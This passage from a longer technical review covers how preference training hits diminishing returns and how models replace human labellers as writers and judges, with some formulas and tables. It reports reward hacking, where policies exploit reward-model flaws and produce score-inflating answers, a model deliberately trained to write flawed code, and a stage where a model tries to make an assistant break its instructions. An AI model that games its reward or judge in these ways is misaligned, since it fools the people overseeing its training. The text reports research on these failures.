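Wen and colleagues say that most studies of assisted judging have not used errors subtle enough to mislead people, though they name a 2022 study of critiques by Saunders and colleagues as an exception. The choice of test errors may matter a great deal. Wen's team tried a detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs of faulty code. It scored 99.3%, where guessing would score 50%, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. It did little better than chance on programs from the team's own PPO-trained model.

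## Why more optimisation brought diminishing returns

Once a laboratory has collected human comparisons, it can continue optimising without hiring more labellers by training the policy for longer, sampling more answers to each prompt or adding prompts. The answers improve at first, but past some point they get worse even as their reward model scores rise. This over-optimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The value of a set of comparisons depends on how far a policy can improve before its answers start to get worse.

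### A large model in place of people

Finding that point directly would require people to judge new answers repeatedly during training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by treating a large reward model's scores as the truth. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They then trained much smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90% of these labels. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

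They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's average gold score to zero. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

PPO: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α reflects how fast the score rises at first, and β reflects how quickly further optimisation erodes the gain. (This β is separate from the multiplier of the KL penalty, which the team set to zero in most runs.) The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000.

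For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on the number of answers:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero and the gold score is α²/(4β). The table uses illustrative values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, rather than the study's own.

| Answers per prompt | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
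| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Sampling sixteen answers per prompt achieves 90% of the possible gain. The last 10% requires about nine times as many answers, and sampling more than that does harm.

The PPO curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β × d. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72, with a gold score of 1.36. The curve then falls more gently than the best-of-n curve, returning to zero at about 2.7 times the peak's d rather than twice. The formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

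The same value of d represents different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. PPO moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for a similar improvement, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. When they compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results looked more similar, although PPO reached a higher peak.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also found that adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. The penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping training early would. The paper warns that this result may depend on its settings.

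DPO has no separate reward model, but it also suffers from over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the PPO formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the ground truth. A quadratic in d, like the best-of-n formula, fits about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

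### Why the true score falls

Random errors in a reward model can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise:

expected gain in true score = gain in proxy score × variance of true score / (variance of true score + variance of noise)

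If the two variances are equal, a gain of 2 in the proxy score brings an expected gain of 1 in the true score. Only half of the measured improvement is real, but more optimisation never makes the answers worse.

Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, such as the answers with five caveats in the earlier example.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a small proxy gave its highest score, 0.23, to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it gave its highest score, 0.90, to a description of a tornado stirring up sharp debris, which had a gold score of −0.34. Results for a single question are erratic, and the proxy's top-scoring answer out of 30,000 had a gold score of 0.55. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

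The gold labels are correct by definition, so the experiment leaves out any over-optimisation that comes from labellers' own mistakes.

Fresh labels help a reward model stay accurate on unfamiliar answers, and the PPO formula offers a rough estimate of the benefit. If a laboratory covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the extra gain is β × d × ln k. In the PPO example, four rounds would raise the score at d = 2.72 from 1.36 to 3.24. This assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds and that distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short.

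### What larger reward models and more comparisons add

With larger proxies, the gold score peaked later and higher. In the best-of-n formula, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of proxy size, as the proxies grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. In the PPO formula, α stayed about the same and β fell. Lowering β from 0.25 to 0.20 in the best-of-n example moves the peak to d = 2.5 and raises the gold score there from 1.00 to 1.25. But a developer has to sample about 1,400 answers per prompt, instead of 148, to reach the new peak and get the full benefit of the better reward model.

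With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that number, more comparisons improved the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but only if they were new. Training on 2,000 comparisons four times was no better than training on them once, while training on 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially. Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons.

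Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence that the developer allows, σ the spread in quality among answers, and p the chance that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt. They prove, for a simplified model of the problem, that the gain can't exceed:

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

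Suppose p is 0.01. With a million comparisons, the logarithm is 9.9, so allowing a divergence of more than 9.9 nats does not raise the limit on the gain. With ten million comparisons, the logarithm is 12.2. Ten times as many comparisons therefore raise the limit by only 11%, from 4.45σ to 4.94σ.

Quality improves slowly with more optimisation because the process resembles picking the best from a set of random draws. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 answers is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Each tenfold increase in the number of answers adds less, even if the judge choosing between them never makes a mistake.

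To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain. A curve based on ln M fit almost equally well, at 99.0%, but a straight line explained only 57%. On the √(ln M) curve, doubling the number of pairs from 300,000 to 600,000 would raise the peak gain by only about 9% of its increase between 600 and 300,000 pairs.

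They then added random noise that changed 33.6% of the labels. The gain still followed roughly the same curve, though less closely. The experiments used neither human labels nor a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so they test the formula only under favourable conditions.

### More computing and larger policies

Hou and colleagues looked for diminishing returns by training more than 20 models, with policies and reward models of 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. The table shows the 9-billion-parameter policy's average scores on five tests, which cover competition and school mathematics, graduate-level science, programming and general exam questions. Before reinforcement learning, its average was 50.7.

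| Reward model | Answers sampled per prompt | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 4 | 52.3 | 52.0 |
| 9 billion parameters | 16 | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| 32 billion parameters | 4 | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| 32 billion parameters | 16 | 53.6 | 53.9 |

PPO gained only 1.6 points with the smaller reward model and four answers per prompt. Using the larger reward model added another 1.2 points. With that larger model, sampling four times as many answers added only 0.1 points.

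Training on more prompts followed a similar pattern. The team had over 200,000 prompts, and the reward rose steadily as PPO trained on more of them, but scores on most of the reasoning tests rose quickly at first and then barely moved.

Larger policies also gained less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for the 200-billion-parameter one. The team also used AlignBench, a Chinese test of general assistance, after removing its mathematics and reasoning questions. On this test, the smaller reward model clearly gave better results than the larger one, and sampling 16 answers per prompt lowered the score. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model may have fitted noise in the preference data.

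About 60% of the data for these reward models was mathematics and code, and for tasks with a definite answer the team trained them on whether the answer was correct. Labellers' tastes therefore can't be the only reason for the small gains.

### When more prompts made the model worse

Adding prompts for reinforcement learning can be cheap because they need no labelled answers, but it does not always improve performance. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance added 5 million new prompts to an original set of 1 million and saw no improvement. Performance peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

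Their main reward model compared each answer with a reference answer, and a score above 0.5 meant that the policy's answer was rated better. About 90% of the new prompts led to scores above 0.5, but when the team read the answers, many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the references and contained patterns that inflated the score.

The team then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, reasoning that the policy had not yet found a way to exploit them. When they added these prompts to the original set, performance kept improving between steps 2,000 and 4,000, whereas it had levelled off with the original set alone. Raising the share of new prompts from 10% to 20% and then 50% made overall performance worse. Shen and colleagues conclude that good training prompts are scarce, but performance may also have fallen because many of the additional prompts were easy to exploit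 with this particular reward model.

Selecting prompts in this way, and starting with mathematics and code, raised a 150-billion-parameter model's score from 34.0 to 35.4 on the team's harder test. Its overall score from human evaluators rose from 64.4 to 67.6. These are modest gains on private tests, and the experiment with different shares of prompts used only a smaller model.

How long training remained useful varied with the source of the reward. When a program checked the answers, scores rose throughout training. When the reward model had a known correct answer to compare with, scores rose until about step 2,800. When it had only the best of several answers from the SFT model, scores rose until about step 2,100 and then fell. This fits the idea that a less reliable reward stops improving scores sooner, but the tasks also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the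 reward.

### Which explanation fits

Some slowing down is unavoidable, even with a perfect judge. This can explain why gains levelled off, but not why answers got worse.

A shortage of labels is part of the explanation. When Hou and colleagues and Shen and colleagues used more samples and prompts, they added no human judgements, so the reward model had no new information about what people wanted. Their results therefore don't show whether more labels would have helped. Gao's team found that more labels helped, and the accuracy of Llama 2's reward models was still rising after 1.4 million comparisons. But if Aouad's formula holds for human labels, buying many more would bring only a small further gain.

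Random noise in the labels is a weaker explanation, and a less serious problem than mistakes that labellers share. Gao's gold labels contained no random errors, yet policies still over-optimised. In Aouad's experiments, more comparisons kept increasing the gain even when noise had changed a third of the labels.

The optimiser was also part of the problem. PPO achieved much less than best-of-n in Hou's tests, and Shen and colleagues found that RLHF did only about as well as choosing the best of five answers from the SFT model. However, PPO kept raising the reward in Hou's runs after test scores had levelled off, so a higher reward no longer meant better answers, and GRPO reached nearly the same scores. A stronger optimiser might well have exploited the reward model's errors sooner.

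Finally, preference training may have had little left to add. Comparisons may mainly improve style and helpfulness, and a good SFT model already has much of both. This would explain why larger policies benefited less. Gao's team also found that a 6-billion-parameter policy, which started from a higher score, gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one. The larger policy was not exploiting the proxy more, since both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. But the steady improvement on ByteDance's program-checked tasks shows that models still had plenty to learn where the reward was reliable.

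A fixed reward model with consistent errors would explain most of these results, including the early gains, the later decline, and the longer improvement on tasks with better rewards. Hou and colleagues also suspect inaccurate rewards, though they did not test this separately from the other possible causes.

### Preference models that kept improving

If the reward model is the bottleneck, training it on far more data should help. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, tested this at Alibaba with about 15 million comparisons from Stack Exchange. They paired answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as the better answer. They trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on the pairs and tested them on three kinds of judgement:

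- Spotting deliberate flaws, such as inserted factual errors or well-written answers that miss the point. Models of every size kept improving as the data increased.
- Recognising correct answers in mathematics, code and other subjects with checkable answers. The largest model improved on all the tests, the 7-billion-parameter model on only some, and the smallest on none.
- Predicting subjective preferences, as recorded by Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators or GPT-4. More data brought no steady improvement at any size.

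Wang and colleagues think style partly explains the results on subjective preferences. Early in training, a model matched the votes on 82% of pairs where the longer answer had won, but only 57% of pairs where the shorter one had. Accuracy on the second group then rose slowly as the model relied less on length. Some of the subjective tests still favoured long or heavily formatted answers, so a model that relied less on style could score lower on them. But even with a correction for length and formatting, more data did not bring steady gains.

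Training on the votes also helped when it was followed by training on ordinary preference data. With 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2, starting from the vote-trained model instead of the plain 72-billion-parameter model raised accuracy in recognising correct mathematical answers from 69.9% to 77.2%. With a dataset of about 800,000 comparisons, it raised accuracy from 79.4% to 83.0%. Gains in predicting Chatbot Arena users' choices were smaller, at 1.9 points with the HelpSteer2 data and 0.8 with the larger dataset.

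The better reward model also improved policies. In Alibaba's own RLHF tests, scores rose from 73.5 to 78.1 for creative writing and from 56.6 to 64.5 for code. On the public test AlpacaEval, the score rose only from 90.9 to 91.0.

People produced all 15 million labels, but by voting on forums instead of making paid comparisons. When Wang and colleagues trained separate models on 800,000 pairs from each forum, the Stack Exchange model scored 84.4 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. This fits the earlier finding that training on preferences inferred from Reddit scores made models worse.

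*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes an even larger dataset of 40 million pairs from public sources, of which the team kept 26 million after checking. A reward model with 8 billion parameters trained on these averaged 85.8 across seven tests, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The amount of data alone did not produce this gain. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the team's starting model. Training on about 290,000 checked pairs, 1.8% of that version's data, was enough to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

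People labelled only a small part of the data. At the rate mentioned earlier, the project's annotators would have made about 80,000 to 120,000 comparisons in nine months, less than half a percent of the final 26 million pairs, though some of the public pairs also had labels from people in other projects. The team used its annotators' comparisons to find the reward model's weak spots and as examples for the language models that labelled further pairs. It then used reward models and language models to check tens of millions more pairs without new human labels.

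Higher scores for a reward model do not guarantee a better policy. The Skywork team found that open reward models had improved from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench without consistent gains on newer tests. The team's own model did improve on the newer tests, including one of real human preferences, where it scored 77.3 compared with 64.2 for the earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

Human checks improved the reward model more when annotators had more information. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their checks raised the model's average score by 0.4 points. When they also had notes on what a good answer to that prompt required, the gain was 1.1 points. In the full procedure, they also searched the web for facts, had code run and consulted other models, and the gain was 3.2 points.

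## Using models as writers and judges

The Skywork team used language models as labellers, part of a shift from people to models that had been under way since 2022. A model can do either of a labeller's jobs, writing answers or choosing between them, and the result is called synthetic data. Each example costs a cent or two instead of a dollar or more. In several direct tests, synthetic data has worked about as well as human data or better, although the models that produced it were themselves trained on human data.

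### Growing a dataset from 175 tasks

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each an instruction with one example. They then used the original GPT-3 to write more. GPT-3 followed instructions poorly, but it could continue a list of them. The process had four steps:

1. A program put eight instructions into a prompt, usually six written by people and two by the model, and GPT-3 continued the list.
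2. GPT-3 labelled each new instruction as a classification task or some other kind.
3. It wrote an input and an answer for the instruction. For classification tasks it wrote the answer first, because otherwise its inputs leaned towards one label. When the task was to spot grammatical errors, for instance, it usually wrote sentences without any.
4. Filters removed instructions that closely resembled existing ones, tasks that involved images, and identical inputs with conflicting answers. The remaining tasks joined the pool for the next round.

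This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 of them and found that 92% of the instructions made sense but only 58% of the answers were correct.

The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 on its own output. On 119 unfamiliar research tasks, its score for overlap with the reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9, compared with 40.8 for an early InstructGPT model trained on human demonstrations. On 252 new requests like those ordinary users might make, the fine-tuned model's rate of acceptable answers was 5 percentage points below that of the same InstructGPT model.

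A model can improve by training on its own answers even when many of them are wrong. GPT-3 had scored badly mainly because it wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop when it should have, and a wrong answer of the right kind and length still teaches it the form of an answer. The gains are likely to run out, however, because the process adds no outside knowledge beyond the 175 tasks. On the users' requests, improvement almost stopped after about 16,000 instructions. Wang and colleagues also suspect that most of the gains are on tasks common in pretraining text.

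### Answers from a stronger model

Better answers to the same instructions helped more than extra instructions. When the team replaced GPT-3's answers with those from text-davinci-003, a later InstructGPT model, the fine-tuned model did 10% better.

Alpaca, the dataset that LIMA's researchers used for comparison, relied on the same combination. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) reports that Alpaca's makers used the Self-Instruct method to produce new requests and text-davinci-003 to answer them. OpenAI had trained that model on human comparisons, so some of its labellers' preferences presumably passed into Alpaca without anyone paying for new labels.

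This approach requires a stronger model to copy from, so it is more useful to developers catching up than to the leader. The copy may also be superficial. Gudibande and colleagues found that smaller models picked up ChatGPT's style but not its accuracy.

A model can instead write the question for an answer that already exists. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a LLaMA model on a small set of examples, then had it write instructions that existing web documents would answer well. The model also selected the best pairs of instructions and documents for further training. After two rounds, it outperformed every other LLaMA-based model on the Alpaca leaderboard that had not been trained on a stronger model's answers. People had written the documents for other reasons, without being paid to produce training data.

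### Judging by written principles

Anthropic used models to replace some of its human judges. Crowdworkers' comparisons had taught its first assistant to avoid harm, but they tended to reward evasive replies. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced those comparisons with a model applying short written principles, which they called a constitution.

The first stage produced demonstrations. A model trained only to be helpful received a prompt meant to provoke a harmful reply. In one example, a user wanted to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app called VeryEasyHack. The software then instructed the model to identify anything harmful in its reply, and the model wrote that the hack would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When instructed to revise the reply, the model advised against the hack. The model critiqued and revised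 its reply four times for each prompt, each time using a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. Anthropic then fine-tuned a base model on the revised replies, along with ordinary helpful answers.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. Large models did almost as well when they revised without writing a critique first. The first revision usually removed most of the harm.

The second stage produces comparisons. The fine-tuned model writes two replies to a prompt. Another model, the judge, receives the conversation, a principle and the two replies, marked A and B. One principle is to choose the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The software takes the probabilities that the judge assigns to A and B and scales them to add up to 100%. If they are 0.45 for A and 0.30 for B, the label is 60% for A and 40% for B.

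With q as A's share, the reward model's loss becomes:

loss = −q × ln σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − q) × ln σ(r(B) − r(A))

The loss is lowest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) equals q, so a 60% label trains the two scores toward a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. A single human choice sets q to 1, which gives the usual loss. The graded labels worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1. When the judge wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1 for nearly every choice, so the team limited those labels to between 40% and 60%.

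Anthropic trained the reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Crowdworkers found the final assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, and it was rarely evasive.

The test gave the new assistant some advantage. Anthropic told the testers to prefer a reply that explained its objections over one that dodged the question, but the crowdworkers who made the older comparisons had no such instruction. New human labels made under the new instruction might have worked as well, but collecting them would have taken much longer than rewriting the few sentences that determined what the model judge rewarded.

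Model-generated labels did not prevent over-optimisation. With too much training, the assistant became overly harsh towards users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful prompts.

### The same answers, labelled twice

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* compared human and model labels under equal conditions, which *Constitutional AI* had not done. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The Google researchers took existing datasets of answer pairs that people had compared and had a large model, PaLM 2 L, judge the same pairs. They then trained one reward model on the human choices and another on the model's, and used each reward model to train a much smaller policy.

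Models can favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so the judge scored every pair in both orders and the label was the average. If an answer scored 70% when it came first and 40% when it came second, its label was 55%.

People then evaluated the trained policies.

| Test | Model labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the SFT model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the SFT model's | 63% | 64% |
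| Replies rated harmless (SFT model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant. In direct comparisons, evaluators preferred the policy trained on model labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies. Its advantage on harmlessness might have been smaller with a better human dataset, because the human labels for that test came from Anthropic's first project, where those labels had encouraged evasive replies.

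The judge did not have to be larger than the policy. With a judge of the same size, evaluators still preferred the new summaries to the SFT model's 68% of the time. The team also tried leaving out the reward model and having the small judge rate each answer from 1 to 10 during training. Evaluators then preferred the new summaries 74% of the time and the new helpful replies 66% of the time. This method also avoids relying on a reward model that goes out of date as the policy changes.

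In the test on helpful replies, the judge and the starting policy had identical parameters. A model can improve from its own ratings if it recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them. Training then makes it produce more of the answers it rates highly. This training can't correct a mistake that the model misses both when writing and when judging.

### Twenty thousand human examples out of a million

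By 2024, a developer could fine-tune a large assistant almost entirely on synthetic data. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), models produced over 98% of the data for SFT and preference training. People annotated only about 20,000 examples, half for SFT and half for preference training, which implies a total of more than a million.

Even the prompts came mostly from a model. NVIDIA used Mixtral, a smaller open model, to list broad topics and then narrower ones. The company added some topics of its own, bringing the total to 3,000. Mixtral wrote questions and writing tasks about each topic, then rewrote them in more detail because the first versions were very short. For mathematics and programming, it wrote problems based on 29,000 keywords.

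NVIDIA also included prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. Mixtral's answers to its own single-turn prompts scored higher for helpfulness on average than its answers to the real ones. NVIDIA concluded that real users ask harder and more complex questions.

The human data had more influence than its 2% share suggests. NVIDIA used the 10,000 examples for the comparison stage, called HelpSteer2, to train the reward model that then filtered and ranked the synthetic answers. The reward model predicted separate human ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and NVIDIA found that this made it less likely to rate an answer as helpful just because it was long.

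### What a fixed budget buys

Studies that compare equal numbers of human and synthetic examples don't account for the main attraction of synthetic data, its low price. Banerjee and colleagues instead gave each source the same budget. They trained the base versions of Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with SFT followed by DPO.

An 8-billion-parameter assistant wrote the synthetic conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. The team gave it a different persona each time to vary the conversations. It wrote two candidates for the last reply, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, compared them 32 times in random order, with the majority result used as the label.

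Each helpfulness example cost 1.02 cents and each summarisation example 1.94 cents. Nearly all of this paid for the repeated judgements. Writing the raw helpfulness conversations cost about $16, while judging those that remained after filtering cost $1,053. With one judgement per pair, an example would have cost about 0.05 cents.

| Budget | Human examples at $1.30 | Synthetic helpfulness examples | Synthetic summarisation examples |
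|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

The team measured how often a judge model, gpt-oss-20b, preferred a trained model's answer to a reference answer. Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and for summaries mostly within the first $100. After that, results levelled off or got worse. When the budget rose to $1,000, Olmo's win rate for helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

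At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. The best human helpfulness data, HelpSteer3, became competitive only at $13,000, where it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. For summaries, human data was still worse at $13,000. Llama's best win rate was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with $13,000 of human data.

Combining human and synthetic data didn't help. The team spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data, and every mixture did worse on average than the better source alone. The Google researchers had also found no benefit from adding model labels to human ones. Neither result rules out more selective combinations, such as having people label only the pairs that are difficult for models.

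The price of human data is an estimate, but the pattern was the same at any price from $1.00 to $1.60 per example. Even at $0.67, the 10,000 human examples would cost $6,700, many times the cost of reaching the best results with synthetic data.

A more serious limitation is that a model did the judging. On 50 pairs for each task, gpt-oss-20b agreed with two of the researchers 72% and 76% of the time on helpfulness, and 78% and 66% of the time on summaries. The two researchers agreed with each other about as often, but the model's judgements could still favour qualities that model-written data encourages. A preference for longer answers is unlikely to explain the results on its own, because models trained on synthetic data gave shorter answers on average than those trained on human data.

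The experiment also compares whole datasets, with different prompts and answers, whereas the Google study changed only the labels. Banerjee and colleagues modelled the format and length of their synthetic data on the two datasets that supplied the test questions, while HelpSteer3's examples were nearly six times as long as those in the helpfulness test set. The synthetic data's similarity to the test data may have helped it, although human data from the same source as the test did worse than HelpSteer3. The results show that this synthetic dataset was better value for small models, but they are weaker evidence on whether models judge better than people.

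### Errors that more labels leave in place

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, treats a model's label as a stand-in for a human choice and examines how far the label's bias affects what the policy learns. Collecting more labels does not remove this bias, just as it does not remove mistakes that human labellers share. Suppose people choose the longer of two answers 40% of the time, while a judge model chooses it 70% of the time. A million labels from the judge would estimate its 70% rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, but that rate would still be 30 points above the human rate. A hundred human labels would estimate the human rate only to within about 10 points, but that would be enough to reveal the gap.

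Repeated judgements from one model have the same weakness. Qwen3-32B's votes on helpfulness matched its own majority choice 92% of the time. This shows that its choices were consistent, but they could still be wrong, because a judge that always favours confident answers would also be consistent. If the model that evaluates the finished assistant has a similar bias, the evaluation may also miss the error.

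Some of these preferences come from people. Pretraining text contains human opinions and mistakes, and many judge models were also trained on human demonstrations or comparisons. In *Constitutional AI*, the model that wrote the critiques and revisions had already been trained on human comparisons to be helpful. The cent or two per example pays for running such models, but not for the human work used to make them.

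Synthetic data can also lack variety. Despite the different personas, Banerjee's generator kept producing the same few conversation openings. The team discarded conversations that contained overused five-word phrases or repeated themselves. These and other checks, such as length limits, reduced 214,528 helpfulness conversations to about 106,000. Filtering removes repetition, but it can't add unusual requests that the generator never produced. Wang and colleagues saw a related problem in Self-Instruct, where GPT-3's existing biases made it hard to produce balanced labels.

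### A 2026 recipe without new annotation

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an assistant without commissioning any human annotation. The team started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters. They trained it first with SFT, then with six stages of reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, programming and web search, and finally with RLHF.

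For SFT, the team combined 17 public datasets into 9 million examples with 27 billion tokens of answers. People would have needed about 20 million hours to write that many tokens, at the earlier estimate of 750,000 hours per billion. Models including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS had written many of the answers. The team made three passes through the data, but test scores levelled off during the first.

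Even before reinforcement learning, the model beat the official GLM-4.5-Air assistant, which came from the same base model, on two instruction-following tests and on two years of a mathematics competition. On IFBench, which tests unfamiliar kinds of instruction, it scored 57.8 and the official assistant scored 33.6. It did worse than the official assistant on graduate-level science questions, scoring 68.2 to 73.9.

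In one stage, a model played a user who tried to make an assistant break earlier instructions. The team had several models take turns as the assistant so that no single style would dominate its synthetic data. The team wrote the first pool of instructions for this stage by hand, and a model later expanded it.

The final RLHF stage reused a lot of earlier human work. Its 75,815 prompts came from conversations that Anthropic's crowdworkers had held for the company's first assistant. The reward model was one of the Skywork models, built with help from that project's annotators. Chang and colleagues did not use Anthropic's original preference labels, because the reward model scored new answers.

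They put this stage last because a learned reward is easier to exploit than an automatic check, and a late stage limits how long the policy trains against that reward. On Arena-Hard, which uses a model to judge responses to open-ended requests, the win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on difficult prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The official GLM-4.5-Air still did better on creative writing, at 60.3%.

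The choice of prompts also mattered. Prompts from HelpSteer3 were more varied, but the reward model could not score the answers consistently, and the policy became worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions. The reward model was also unreliable at judging whether an answer met a complicated set of requirements. The team therefore kept prompts with such requirements out of the RLHF stage and trained on them earlier, where programs checked many of the requirements.

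## Rewards that a program can check

A reward model estimates how much people would like an answer. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, a developer can instead use a program that checks whether the final answer is right. A confident tone doesn't affect the result, and the program can check millions of answers without a labeller, though somebody still has to supply problems whose answers a program can check.

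### One problem, sixteen attempts

Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, gives the example of adding up all the prime numbers below 20. The correct total is 77. A round of training on this problem might go as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions and puts each final answer in a box, a convention from mathematical typesetting.
2. A program extracts the number from each box. If it is 77 the reward is 1, and otherwise the reward is 0.
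3. The software works out how much better or worse each solution did than the group as a whole.
4. An update makes the tokens in the correct solutions more likely and the tokens in the incorrect ones less likely.

A common way to compare the solutions is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO replaces PPO's value function with the group's average reward:

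advantage of a solution = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct solution has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each incorrect one has −0.58. These values change as the policy improves.

| Correct solutions out of 16 | Advantage of each correct solution | Advantage of each incorrect solution |
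|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success on a hard problem therefore has a large effect, and so does a rare mistake on an easy one. The update uses a clipped ratio, as PPO does.

Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, so when the final answer is correct, training also reinforces any false steps in the solution. A solution that counts 1 as a prime and then makes the sum 1 too low still reaches 77 and gets the full reward. This matters less over many problems, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does.

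A value function could in principle assign credit more precisely, but it has to predict the final reward from an unfinished solution, which is difficult when the model may later revise what it has written. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a test on competition mathematics in which PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when PPO's λ was at its usual value of 0.95. PPO nearly matched GRPO when λ was 1, a setting at which each token's advantage depends on the final reward and no longer on the value function's predictions at later tokens.

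GRPO can use a reward model instead of a program to mark solutions. *DeepSeekMath* did this, sampling 64 solutions to each question. A 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

### How long a problem stays useful

A program can use the same answer key to check solutions from every later version of the model, because the correct answer to a problem such as "What is the sum of the primes below 20?" is always 77. Preference comparisons go out of date as the policy changes. Lambert notes that instruction tuning usually makes one or two passes through its data, while training with verifiable rewards may make hundreds or thousands of passes over a few problems.

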